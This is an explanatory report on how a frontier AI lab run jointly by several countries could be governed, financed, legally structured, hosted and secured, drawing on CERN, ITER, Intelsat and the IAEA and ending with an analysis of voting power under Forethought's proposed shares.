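# Governing, financing and securing a frontier AI lab run jointly by several countries

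## What a jointly run frontier AI lab is and who has proposed one

A jointly run frontier AI lab, or joint lab, is a laboratory that several states own or govern together to develop frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models at a given time. No joint lab has yet produced a frontier model. Private companies in the United States and China build nearly all of them, and joint labs remain proposals from researchers and think tanks. Some proposals would give mid-sized countries their own supplier of frontier models, while others would put the world's most advanced AI development in one place and forbid it everywhere else. Most take their name and part of their design from an organisation that governments already run together, such as CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva.

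### What a frontier lab consists of

A frontier lab needs researchers and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, housed in large data centres. The researchers use the chips for training runs, computations of weeks or months that adjust billions of numbers inside a model, called the model weights, until the model gets better at its tasks. Everything the lab then offers, from chatbots to coding tools, works by running the weights on more chips. In *CERN for AI* (September 2024), Juijn, Pataki and colleagues estimated that the largest training run of 2023 used about ten billion times as much computation as the largest of 2010.

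Control of the weights matters more than control of the building, because the weights can be copied and used elsewhere, while a government that seizes a data centre without them gets only chips. The weights are "just a list of numbers", as Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at the AI company OpenAI, puts it in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, so keeping them secure means keeping them secret. A thief who copies them pays nothing for the research or the training run and can operate the model wherever there are enough chips.

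The lab's location still matters because the weights have to be stored on some country's territory. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes that every founding member (a state that signs the lab's first agreement) hold one part of the encrypted weights, if the engineering allows it, and have access to switches that shut down the data centres. This is meant to stop the United States from taking over the machines once they hold a valuable model. Know-how can also leak. Brundage worries that if everyone in the project learns every improvement in training methods, a defector could help an outside project keep up. He would try splitting that knowledge among teams, though he concedes that too much splitting might make it impossible for outsiders to trust the lab.

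### Why governments would share one

The most obvious reason for countries to run a lab jointly is its cost. Juijn and colleagues, writing for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, judged the investment too large for any single European government or company. Their plan called for €30–35 billion over three years. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI, estimates that, if current trends continue, a training run would cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade.

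In Europe and among the middle powers, the main motive for a joint lab is access to advanced AI. The United States holds about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%, according to the Paris Peace Forum's summary of *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025). A country without its own models can either adopt foreign ones, risking dependence and coercion, or fall behind. The *Blueprint* proposes that mid-sized economies, which it calls "bridge powers", pool their chips, staff and data.

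The third motive is mutual restraint. Brundage writes that when companies have similar capabilities, any company that stopped to fix a safety problem would lose its place, while a project far ahead of the rest could take its time. Forethought also fears that a single country might end up in control of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). It expects partners who fear being overpowered by one another to insist on checks and balances.

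A joint lab founded to give its members access to frontier AI adds a competitor to the race, while one founded to restrain the race works only if the other labs are merged into it or banned. Most disagreements between the published proposals follow from the choice between these conflicting aims.

### Labs that would replace the others

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), is the most restrictive proposal. The consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Signatory states would ban all other training runs above a set amount of computation, have cloud-computing companies enforce the ban, and restrict exports of AI chips to countries that stayed out or cheated. The paper suggests a limit of 10²⁴ arithmetic operations per run. That is about a tenth of the 10²⁵ that Juijn and colleagues give for GPT-4, the OpenAI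 model released in March 2023 and already on sale when the limit was proposed.

Inside the consortium, researchers would start from models of roughly GPT-4's ability and rebuild them so that people can inspect their workings and know the limits of their abilities. They would build stronger models only after proving that the current ones were safe, and would stop work if they could not. The first products would be narrow scientific tools, such as tools for medicine, which members could share at almost no cost. The three authors say they do not address whether such a ban is politically feasible.

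Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI", published in January 2026, also proposes a monopoly, but with fewer members. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to chipmaking. The United States would hold a narrow majority of the votes, and China could join later as an ordinary member. The project would hire one or more existing companies instead of building a new lab, and would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt, continuing until it reached superintelligence. Non-members that refrained from training frontier models would receive cheap access and a share of the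 equity.

Under Forethought's proposal, members would need the project's approval for any training run above 10²⁷ operations. That limit is a thousand times higher than the one Hausenloy and colleagues proposed about two years earlier, which they had expected to lower as better methods produced more capable models from the same amount of computation. The gap suggests that a fixed number in a treaty would quickly become outdated. Forethought would let the project revise its limit, and it describes the whole note as work in progress whose specifics are probably wrong.

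Brundage proposes a growing coalition of companies and countries. The partners would first build chips and data centres able to resist the most capable thieves (the top level of a five-level security scale from RAND, an American research organisation), then agree on a safety plan, and only then pool their methods for making models stronger. He puts security first because he thinks somebody would probably steal anything the partners invented before then.

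### Labs that would join the field

The Centre for Future Generations followed its 2024 report with a fuller institutional plan, *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025). The proposed lab would study how to make general-purpose AI interpretable and reliable, scale the most promising approaches into large systems, build applications for public needs, and work on hardware. It would not restrict other developers. Programme directors with wide freedom would fund outside universities and firms, as the American defence research agency ARPA does, while in-house teams would handle work that needs secrecy or daily contact. The first members would be European Union and neighbouring states, plus trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada.

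Joshua Tan, Brandon Jackson, Robin Berjon and Diane Coyle want an "Airbus for AI", which Public AI's *An Airbus for AI* (2025) describes as an international public-private frontier lab "for the rest of the world". It would have open infrastructure and serve countries such as Canada, Japan and Singapore, which spend billions on national AI programmes without reaching the frontier. If that openness extends to the weights, the members have little left to steal from one another, but they also give up any say over what others do with the model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's bridge-power memo, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), makes a more commercial case. It argues that high-value industries want AI they can control and rely on, and that countries with strong data protection and courts could supply it.

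### One name, five ideas

"CERN for AI" has meant most of these things at one time or another. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) reviewed CERN's history and the proposals made in its name. It identified five distinct concepts and found that their advocates had no consistent opinion on form, function or purpose. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus floated the phrase at a Geneva summit in 2017, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP). The European research network CLAIRE, in its *CERN for AI*, uses it to mean publicly owned computing infrastructure and research done before commercial competition begins. Others mean a laboratory that studies the safety of other people's models and builds none of its own. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, invoked CERN in 2024 when describing a council to pool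 Europe's AI resources. *The European Commission is playing with words*, a commentary in Science Business, replied that none of the Commission's initiatives contained a "CERN model".

RAND's researchers judge the five concepts using Porter's five forces, a business strategy framework that examines a venture's rivals, suppliers, customers, possible substitutes and likely new competitors. The framework is useful because it covers commercial pressures that the comparison with scientific projects can miss. Unlike CERN, which has no commercial rivals, a joint lab that builds models would compete with wealthy companies and buy its chips from the same few suppliers they use.

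### The organisations behind the analogies

CERN builds and runs particle accelerators that no single European country could afford. About two dozen states, nearly all of them European, own and fund it. It shows that governments can share a very expensive machine for seventy years, but it does fundamental science, and its 27-kilometre accelerator cannot be copied onto a drive as an AI model can.

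The European Union and six countries, including the United States, Russia and China, jointly own ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. Rivals can evidently build something together, but the reactor is more than a decade late, and AI developers release several generations of models in that time.

Airbus, which makes airliners, is now a publicly traded company in which the French, German and Spanish governments hold minority stakes. It shows that governments can jointly break a foreign firm's dominance, but it took about three decades to outsell Boeing, and an aircraft, unlike an AI model, cannot be duplicated by copying a file.

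A small group of countries set up Intelsat in 1964 under American leadership. It ran communications satellites for its members, whose telecommunications bodies owned shares in it until it was privatised in 2001. Intelsat is the nearest model for joint ownership with one dominant partner, but its members never had to fear that the dominant partner would use the satellites to overpower them.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna sets nuclear safety standards and inspects nuclear sites. Most of the world's countries are members, and they govern it. Its work offers many lessons on checking what others do in their own facilities, but very few on running a lab.

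### The doubts, and the replies

Intergovernmental projects are slow. Konrad Seifert estimates on his blog that CERN took almost four and a half years to go from the first public proposal to a ratified convention, and its members still had to build it. Chatham House, the British policy institute, warns that big science projects often suffer delays and cost overruns, but it notes that a data centre can grow much faster than an accelerator because AI chips and servers are modular. Modularity speeds up construction but not negotiation. To shorten the negotiation, Forethought proposes starting with a small group, as Intelsat did, and contracting with companies that already know how to train models.

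The objection that a joint lab would lag behind the frontier is harder to answer. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a 2026 essay, argues that a new lab would stay two or three generations behind the leading companies unless they paused. Chatham House adds that such a lab would depend on the companies for information about the strongest systems and would struggle to recruit people who want to work on them. Petropoulos and colleagues replied to this "defeatism" by citing DeepSeek, a Chinese company that came close to the leaders with far fewer resources, and argued that newer training methods had made spending less of an advantage. DeepSeek shows that a poorer lab can get close, but it is a single private firm with no member governments to consult, so its success doesn't establish that a joint lab could do the same.

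Proposals that absorb the leading companies avoid the distance problem, but companies and governments may resist joining. The same essay would support a pause combined with a merger of the frontier labs, but its author does not expect a merger, partly because of the chief executives' egos, and thinks that even Mistral, the French AI company, would resist joining. Forethought points to what the United States would gain from joining: shared costs, foreign talent and first claim on scarce chips. It also lists threats that partners could make, such as withholding chipmaking machines. It grants that many of these demands look unlikely today but bets that governments would behave differently if they believed AGI was close, an assumption on which every monopoly proposal mainly depends.

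More partners also means more people who can leak secrets. Forethought lists this among the disadvantages of an international project compared with a purely American one, and Hausenloy and colleagues admit that including more countries may directly weaken security. They would let many states join the ban but few take part in the most sensitive research, with staff in separate compartments under strict background checks. They cite the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak, as proof that large projects can keep secrets. It is a poor example because Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British delegation, passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union. A joint lab would also have to admit vetted scientists on loan from allies. A better reply to the concern about leaks is to compare a joint lab with private companies, since Forethought expects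 governments to provide better security than they do.

A last objection, made in *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, is that the bottleneck in AI safety is enforcement and political will, so governments should first agree on binding limits and then create an inspectorate like the IAEA. But a joint lab and an inspectorate are compatible. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes both, with an American-led public-private partnership among allies as the developer.

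### The political setting in late 2026

Governments have so far moved further towards the inspectorate than towards a shared frontier lab. On 21 September 2026 the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which 22 leaders endorsed, as Hindustan Times (2026) reported. It asks companies for mandatory testing and independent evaluation before release, and asks United Nations members to explore an institution that could set standards, verify compliance and convene governments when AI systems cross agreed thresholds. It is not binding and does not specify the thresholds. The leaders of Canada, Germany and Australia signed, but China, Britain, France and the United States, which would hold the majority in Forethought's project, are not on the list. European Union leaders held their first in-depth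 discussion of AI at an informal meeting in Dublin and will return to it on 5 February 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*. The Commission is mobilising about €30 billion for seven large AI computing centres, roughly the sum the Centre for Future Generations wanted for a single lab, and seven European countries launched a smaller non-profit research lab, EFAI, on 2 December, as Libnanews reported in *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*.

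## Choosing the legal form, the members and the host country

Seven governments are now working through the choices that founders of a joint lab face. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) in Paris with the European Commission. According to the French presidency's announcement, *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), they want a non-profit lab that practises open science and takes on projects too long-term for venture capital alone and too demanding in computing power and engineering for universities. Private partners, including the American chipmaker AMD and Schwarz Digits, the IT arm of a German retail group, have pledged €800 million over five years.

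### Who decides what in EFAI

The founders plan two bodies. One is a European digital infrastructure consortium (EDIC), a legal entity that the Commission can create for a joint digital project when at least three EU states apply. The consortium will pool computing capacity from the member states and the EU. The other body is the lab, a non-profit European company whose shareholder is the consortium, as Libnanews reports.

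This arrangement gives the governments the shares and the machines and leaves the science to the lab, which will hire the researchers, choose the projects and divide the computing time among them. An advisory committee will help choose the lab's leaders, its first lines of research and the rules for allocating public computing time. Its members are researchers and entrepreneurs who sit as individuals, including Bernhard Schölkopf of Germany's Max Planck network and, according to Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży*, Piotr Sankowski, who heads the Polish research institute IDEAS. The consortium cannot exist without the Commission's approval, which the Commission has promised to speed up.

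The companies' role is less clear. They pledged most of the billion euros or more announced for the first phase, but the consortium is the only shareholder Libnanews names. They might still gain a formal say, because states hold the majority of votes in an EDIC's assembly, according to the European Commission's *European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC)*, which leaves room for other members to hold a minority. Even without a vote, a partner that supplies computing time and engineers can influence the lab by threatening to withdraw them.

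The founders have yet to create either body or choose a director. Each state still has to set its own commitment, according to Paperjam's *IA*, and nobody has announced how much of the companies' €800 million the lab will receive in cash. The founders also have not chosen the licences for the lab's results, models and weights, so it is unclear whether outside firms and universities can reuse them or how much the lab will have to keep secret.

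### How far EFAI is from a frontier language model

The Élysée places EFAI's work "beyond Large Language Models", and the founders do not describe a rival to the leading chatbots. Libnanews lists models of the physical world, which might predict how a scene will change after an action, as well as learning methods, simulation and tools to speed up science. These are only directions, since the lab's leaders will choose the first programmes.

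EFAI may originally have been meant to be closer to a frontier lab. It appears to be the successor to the European Frontier AI Initiative, which France, Germany and the Commission had planned to launch in the first quarter of 2026. The Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI initiative* quoted that plan's aim to "develop models that push the frontiers of AI". MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* listed the early priorities as reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), AI agents, physical AI and world models. Some of the press still treats EFAI as a frontier project. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, for example, describes a joint lab for "frontier AI models".

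The budget supports the more modest reading. CFG cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that from 2027 only organisations with billion-dollar budgets will be able to afford frontier training, and CFG says development costs are growing 3.5-fold a year. EFAI's private pledges average €160 million a year, some of it in kind. If CFG's growth rate held, the equivalent of a model that cost €1 billion in 2027 would cost more than €12 billion in 2029, while EFAI's pledges stayed level. The public computing time under discussion would keep only about 11,400 processors running around the clock, which is enough for serious experiments with new methods but not for matching the largest training runs.

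European work on frontier models will continue outside EFAI. At the same Paris summit, Mistral and ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, agreed to develop European computing capacity for advanced models (Boursorama, *Huit géants industriels européens s'engagent sur des projets*, 2026). EFAI will therefore teach more about legal design than about whether governments can jointly build a frontier model.

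### Four legal forms

Founders can set up a treaty organisation, an EDIC or a company that the states own, or sign a contract with an existing AI company. The forms differ most in how much they protect the lab from courts and governments.

| Form | Time to set up | Who can sue it | Who audits it | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty organisation | Usually years, because national parliaments must ratify the treaty | Almost nobody without its consent; staff and suppliers go to special tribunals or arbitration | Auditors chosen by the council, often a member's national audit office | The members agree to dissolve it, too few remain, or the treaty expires |
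| EDIC | Roughly four months to a year after the application | Members, suppliers and outsiders, in the courts that EU law and the law of its seat designate | Auditors under the law of its seat; the Commission receives annual reports | By the procedure in its statutes, or because the Commission withdraws its founding decision |
| State-owned company | Weeks to register, but much longer if the owners disagree on terms | Anyone with an ordinary legal claim | Commercial auditors, and national audit offices where the law allows | A shareholders' vote or insolvency |
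| Contract with an AI company | Months, depending on the negotiation | The parties, for breach; outsiders sue the company | Whoever the contract names | Expiry or early termination |

A treaty organisation has its own legal personality, so it can own property, hire staff and sign contracts in its own name. It also has immunities, so national courts generally cannot hear cases against it, and the host's police need its consent to enter its premises. Negotiating a treaty takes time, but founders can start work before ratification. CERN's founders set up a provisional council in 1952, chose Geneva that autumn, and broke ground in May 1954, four months before the convention took effect. ITER took far longer. Mikhail Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan backed an international fusion project in 1985, but the ITER agreement did not enter into force until 2007.

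Immunity protects the lab from harassment by a hostile member, but it also leaves injured outsiders with few remedies. In 2008, critics who feared that CERN's new collider might create dangerous black holes asked the European Court of Human Rights to halt it, while others sued in Hawaii. The European court refused to intervene, and the American court ruled that it had no jurisdiction. CERN had good scientific answers to these fears, but a lab whose models could help someone attack a power grid would face claims that are harder to dismiss, and immunity would keep judges from examining them. The European Court of Human Rights accepted the European Space Agency's immunity in 1999 partly because the agency gave staff another way to pursue complaints. Founders of a joint lab could give outsiders a remedy too, by waiving immunity for damage its models cause and insuring against that damage.

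An EDIC is quicker to set up because the law it relies on, the European Parliament and Council's *Decision (EU) 2022/2481* (2022), is already in force and has articles on liability, jurisdiction, winding-up and control. France, Italy, Germany and the Netherlands applied for an EDIC on open digital tools on 8 July 2025 and the Commission created it on 29 October, according to the Polish text of the founding decision, the European Commission's *Decyzja wykonawcza Komisji (UE) 2025/2170* (2025). An EDIC on blockchain services seems to have taken eleven months, judging by the dates in the European Commission's *Decyzja wykonawcza Komisji (UE) 2024/1432* (2024), and one on public administration a year, judging by those in the European Commission's *Decyzja wykonawcza Komisji (UE) 2025/2414* (2025). EFAI's organisers want operations to begin in the second quarter of 2027, so they need a process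 almost as fast as the one for open digital tools.

Member states write an EDIC's statutes and can tailor its voting rules, contributions and governing bodies. One EDIC, the Alliance for Language Technologies, aims to create large language models for European languages, so the form can be used for AI development. But an EDIC's members cannot give it CERN's protections by themselves, because it operates under EU law and, on matters EU law doesn't cover, the law of the country where it has its seat.

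A company is the simplest legal form for hiring people at market salaries and signing commercial deals, and it need not seek profit. European XFEL, which runs a giant X-ray laser near Hamburg, is a non-profit German company backed by an intergovernmental convention, and its shareholders represent the partner countries. Urenco, which enriches uranium, is a closer precedent for a dangerous technology. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed in the Treaty of Almelo (1970) to develop enrichment together. A committee of the three governments supervises secrecy and the spread of the technology, while the company runs the plants as a business. National rivalry can still affect the management of a state-owned company, as it did at Airbus, but a treaty can at least leave security decisions to the governments instead of the company's board.

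Contracting with an existing company is the quickest way to get a capable lab, because the company already has the researchers and the chips. The American government has long done something similar at Los Alamos, a nuclear-weapons laboratory that it owns and hires a contractor to operate. Forethought's proposed project would also hire existing companies. Founders who do not own the site are in a weaker position than the American government. The company remains subject to its home country's orders, its best researchers can resign, and unless the contract settles who owns the weights, the founders may have nothing left when the contract expires.

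The legal form also depends on the lab's purpose. A lab set up as a company or by contract can produce models for member governments, but neither form can oblige a state to ban other labs' training runs. Proposals to give the lab a monopoly therefore require a treaty between states, or at least matching national laws, however they organise the lab. If the lab is only meant to be one more supplier, a company under a short intergovernmental agreement seems better than a full treaty organisation, because it can start sooner and outsiders can sue it.

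### A small founding group or a broad one

Small groups of countries agree faster than large ones. Eleven countries signed Intelsat's interim agreements in August 1964, and the organisation was launching satellites long before its permanent agreements took effect in 1973, by which time many more countries had joined. Starting under temporary rules let the founders postpone the hardest bargaining. This approach suits a technology that changes as quickly as AI, but early members may write rules in their own favour, leaving later ones to accept them or stay out.

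Broad groups bring more money, staff and political support, but also more vetoes. CFG advised the planners of the Frontier AI Initiative to avoid decisions by consensus, citing earlier European ventures as warnings. Disagreement among members delayed the choice of a site for ITER. Its six partners had split evenly between a French and a Japanese site by the end of 2003, and they did not settle on France until June 2005. Japan got compensation, including a disproportionate share of the research posts and the right to propose the first director-general.

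EFAI starts with seven states and is open to more. An EDIC must let any EU state join on fair and reasonable terms throughout its life. This rule suits schools and public services. The education consortium launched in November 2026 has eight states and a Dutch host, according to Calea Europeană's *Roxana Mînzatu, la lansarea consorțiului european EDU-EDIC*. The rule would suit a secretive frontier lab much less, because the founders could not simply keep out an EU government whose security services they distrusted. They could try to make security standards part of the fair terms, or put the sensitive work in the company and restrict access there.

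Non-EU countries such as Britain and Canada, which CFG wanted as partners, cannot found an EDIC. They could join one, but only with a minority of the votes, because EU states keep the majority. If they contributed on the scale of France or Germany, they would have good reason to ask for a different legal form.

Tiers of membership let founders admit more countries without treating them all alike. At CERN, full members vote in the council, while associate members pay less and have no vote. The United States and Japan are observers, though their scientists work on CERN's experiments. Forethought's proposal would create similar tiers for founders, ordinary members and countries that receive rewards without joining.

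CERN's membership tiers divide votes and costs, and a frontier lab also needs tiers for knowledge. A country could safely receive cheap use of a model without learning how to train it, and could vote on safety rules without having staff near the weights. Hausenloy and colleagues make this distinction by proposing a ban that covers many countries and a research group with few members. But countries in the outer tier must trust the inner tier's account of its own work, which is the work they have most reason to fear.

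### Whether to include China

The case for including China is strongest if the lab is intended to restrain the AI race. China has its own frontier developers and more computing capacity than any country except the United States. A lab that excluded it would therefore not have a monopoly, and the members would feel pressure to hurry. Exclusion can also produce a competitor. In 2011 the US Congress barred NASA from most direct cooperation with China. China, which had no part in the International Space Station, began assembling its own station in 2021.

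ITER is the usual example of rivals sharing a laboratory, and its members have kept working together through the war in Ukraine. But ITER's members want to share what they learn. Each is entitled to the knowledge the project generates, and a fusion reactor gives nobody a quick military advantage. A frontier lab would have to withhold much of its knowledge from members that distrusted one another. If China joined as a full partner, it could learn the methods and then leave, and Beijing would fear the same of Washington.

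Forethought's proposal to admit China later as an ordinary member protects the founders' secrets but gives China little reason to wait. Hausenloy and colleagues' proposal to separate the ban from the research is more promising for a first agreement, because China could accept inspected limits on training without the founders having to admit Chinese engineers to the lab. China would still need assurance that the lab's models would never be used as weapons against it, and it is hard to let non-members inspect the lab while keeping its work secret.

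The argument for including China is weak if the lab is meant to free mid-sized countries from dependence on American and Chinese companies. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said at the Paris summit that both the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year. Admitting either as a dominant partner would recreate that dependence within the lab.

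### What the host state can do

Any host government will control the roads, electricity and border that the lab depends on. In host agreements, governments normally promise not to enter the site, seize property or obstruct staff. These promises make interference more politically damaging, but no foreign court can send police to enforce them.

Refusing visas is the simplest way for a host country to put pressure on a joint lab. The United States promised in its 1947 agreement with the United Nations not to impede travel to the headquarters in New York, yet in 1988 it refused a visa to Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader. The General Assembly moved its debate to Geneva to hear him. A lab could not respond this way if the host kept out one member's engineers, because it could not move its data centre.

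A host can also withhold what the lab produces. In the 1970s Iran lent about $1 billion towards Eurodif, a uranium-enrichment plant in France, and acquired an indirect stake in it. After the 1979 revolution, France refused to deliver enriched uranium. The two governments settled the dispute over the money in 1991, but Iran never received the uranium. A country that helped pay for a joint lab's model would be similarly vulnerable if the model ran only abroad, whatever its shareholding.

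A government can take control of a company without seizing its buildings. In September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 emergency law to gain power over major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. The owner kept its shares, and the government suspended the order in November. A treaty organisation has more legal protection than a company against such intervention, so founders who do not trust the host have a reason to choose one, even though it takes longer to set up.

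CERN's founders limited any one host's influence partly by accident. The laboratory began on Swiss land, after voters in the canton of Geneva backed it by more than two to one in 1953. In 1965, France and Switzerland agreed to let it expand across the border. Neither country now controls the whole site, but the accelerator is a single ring under both, so either could stop it. The laboratory also draws most of its electricity from France. During the 2022 energy crisis, CERN chose to end its running year two weeks early to ease the strain on the grid, which illustrates how much such a machine depends on the countries around it.

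ITER's members gave their organisation immunities in France but also accepted French rules on nuclear safety, licensing and the environment. In early 2022 the French nuclear regulator used those rules to withhold permission for a key stage of the reactor's assembly, and the organisation had to answer its concerns about radiation shielding and components that did not fit together. The same arrangement would make sense for a frontier lab, with the host enforcing published safety rules and the lab protected from the host's other orders. It would be harder to police than ITER's, because a government could present a political shutdown as a safety measure, and AI does not yet have an equivalent of the long-established standards for nuclear sites.

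Forethought accepts that the United States will have great physical power and tries to limit how much depends on it. It would put about half of the project's data centres in the United States and the rest elsewhere. Data centres are easier to split between countries than particle accelerators, since a lab can run the same model in several places. If the US government seized the data centres on its territory, the other members could continue on their own machines, provided they held a usable copy of the weights. However, each additional site gives thieves another target, and a large training run is easier when the chips are close together on fast connections.

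If the United States breaks the agreement, it will still have half the machines, which may be enough to run a very capable model. The protection therefore depends on whether the host can use the weights stored there and on who holds the shutdown switches.

EFAI faces a milder version of this trade-off. Its consortium must have its seat in one of the participating states, but its computing time will come from public machines whose locations the founders have not announced. Spreading the work over several countries would prevent any one host from controlling all of it. But Libnanews points out that the value of the computing time for the most demanding experiments depends on whether the lab can group enough processors together.

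## Dividing the votes

A host government can keep every promise and still get its way if it holds enough votes on the council, where member governments decide the lab's affairs. Founders therefore must decide how many votes each member gets and how large a majority each kind of decision needs. CERN, ITER and the IAEA each did this differently. Forethought's proposal can be compared with them because it gives a number for every share.

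### Equal votes at CERN

Under Article V.4 of CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), each member state has one vote, regardless of how much it pays. A simple majority of the states voting settles ordinary matters (Article V.5). More important decisions need larger majorities, which CERN (2023) lists in an annex to its council's rules of procedure. The yearly budget needs two thirds of the states voting (V.2(c)). Appointing or dismissing the director, starting a new research programme and setting the contribution scale all need two thirds of the whole membership (VI.1(a), II.4 and VII.1(b)). Admitting a new member takes a unanimous vote (III.2(a)), and an amendment to the convention has no effect until every member has accepted it in writing (X.2).

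Abstentions do not count as votes, so it matters whether a threshold is a share of the states voting or of the whole membership. In a council of 24 members, 12 could pass a budget if six others abstained, but 16 would still have to approve a new director. A government that dislikes a budget can therefore abstain without stopping the laboratory's work, but absences and abstentions do not reduce the number of votes needed to appoint a director.

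Small states can outvote the large ones that pay most of the bill, but the council may cap the percentage of a programme's cost that any one state has to pay. Once it has set a cap, any state in that programme can veto a change to it (VII.1(b)(i)). The convention could take effect only after at least seven states, together accounting for at least 75% of the contributions, had ratified it (XVIII.1).

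Equal votes are easier to accept when no member supplies most of the equipment. If one country provided half of a joint lab's chips, it would have the same vote as the smallest member, and it could build a frontier model without the others if it were outvoted too often.

### Unanimity and weighted votes at ITER

Each of ITER's seven members kept a veto over the decisions they cared about most. Article 6(8) of the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006) requires unanimity for appointing, replacing or extending the director, setting the total budget for each phase, changing the division of costs, admitting members, recommending amendments and taking out loans. Changing the voting system also requires unanimity, so a majority cannot use its votes to give itself more power.

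On everything else, including the annual budget, members first try to reach consensus. If they fail, they vote (Article 6(9)), with weights that reflect each member's contributions (Article 6(10)). The council's rules of procedure set the weights and thresholds, which the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2006) summarised in draft. During construction, Euratom, the European Union's atomic energy community, has three votes and each of the other six members has one, and a decision needs six of the nine votes. During operation, Euratom has six votes, Japan and the United States three each, and China, India, South Korea and Russia two each. A decision then needs 11 of the 20 votes, cast by at least four members.

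Euratom accepted a third of the votes during construction while agreeing to pay 5/11 of the cost, or about 45%. As a further protection for the host, decisions on the French safety, licensing and environmental rules need Euratom's agreement.

### Reserved seats at the IAEA

The IAEA has too many members to run its affairs through a full council, so it gives most of the work to a Board of Governors with 35 seats. Under Article VI.E of its Statute, each board member has one vote. Decisions on the size of the budget need two thirds of those present and voting, and most other decisions need a simple majority. Since every vote is equal, governments have fought over who gets a seat.

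Under Article VI.A of the International Atomic Energy Agency's statute, the outgoing board each year gives seats on the next board to the ten member states most advanced in atomic technology, and to the most advanced state in any of eight world regions that has none among the ten. The General Conference, in which every member state has one vote, elects another 22 board members, most of them by region.

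This arrangement came out of a dispute. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) traces it through the agency's archives. The American draft of 1955 proposed 16 seats, ten of them for the main contributors of technical help and nuclear material. Israel complained that no major international organisation used "so tortuous a method" to choose its governing body. Burma feared a monopoly, and India's delegate warned of a new colonial situation if a few industrial countries dominated the board. Belgium, then a leading producer of nuclear raw material, replied that producers deserved seats by right, since there would be no agency without them. A working group of 12 countries settled on 23 seats in 1956.

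A joint lab that reserved seats for the countries with the most chips would face both arguments again. The IAEA's rule has the advantage of setting a criterion instead of listing countries, so the board can recognise a newcomer each year without rewriting the treaty. Forethought's proposal names its nine founders and gives them lasting rights, so a country that became important to chipmaking five years later would have to join on lesser terms.

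Changing the number of seats is much harder. Members enlarged the IAEA's board in 1963 and again in 1973. The General Conference approved a third enlargement in 1999, but it was still not in force in 2026, because two thirds of all members must accept it through their own constitutional procedures. According to the IAEA, the conference continues to urge members to accept it.

### Why vote share is a poor guide to power

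Voting power is a member's ability to change the outcome of a vote, and it can differ greatly from the member's share of the votes. Suppose that three countries hold 49, 48 and 3 votes, and that a decision needs more than 50. Any two of them can pass a measure, but none can do so alone, so the country with 3 votes has as much power as the country with 49. If the largest country then buys two votes from the second, it holds 51 and can decide every vote alone, which leaves the other two with 49 votes between them but no power.

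Governments have made the mistake of giving a country a vote that could not affect the result. In the council of the European Economic Community, which began work in 1958, France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. Passing a proposal from the European Commission took 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg's vote would have decided the result only if the other countries' votes in favour totalled 11, which was impossible because those countries all had an even number of votes.

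One way to measure a member's voting power is to list every way the other members could vote and count the cases in which that member's vote decides the result. At ITER during construction, the six smaller members can split between yes and no in 64 ways. Euratom's vote decides the result in 41 of them, when three, four or five of the others vote yes. Each smaller member's vote decides the result in 11 of 64 cases. Euratom has nearly four times the power of any other member with three times the votes, but it cannot block a decision that the other six all support.

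The operating rules limit the large members more than their voting weights suggest. Europe and the United States together hold nine of the 20 votes, so the other five members can outvote them with 11. Adding Japan brings the total to 12, which is enough votes, but the rules also require four members. A similar rule would suit a lab run by mid-sized countries, where the most likely problem is two or three large payers deciding matters among themselves.

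Counting cases in this way treats every combination of votes as equally likely. In practice, allies tend to vote together, and a small member with a strong patron may never vote independently. The method is still useful for finding rules under which a member's vote cannot change the outcome, however the others vote.

### Working through Forethought's shares

Forethought's proposed lab would give votes in proportion to equity. The United States would hold 52%, and the eight other founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, meaning those that don't train frontier models outside the project. Half of that 10% would be divided equally among them and half by population. Later members could buy the remaining 23% in stages.

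Most decisions would need a simple majority. The United States could make these alone, since everyone else together would hold only 48% of the votes. The eight allies would provide 15% of the investment but could not change the outcome of these decisions.

Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. If all 100 points were cast, the threshold would be 66.67, and the United States would need 14.67 points from others. If the eight allies held equal shares of 1.875 points, seven of them would add only 13.125. Unless someone else also voted with it, the United States would then need all eight, so each ally would have a veto.

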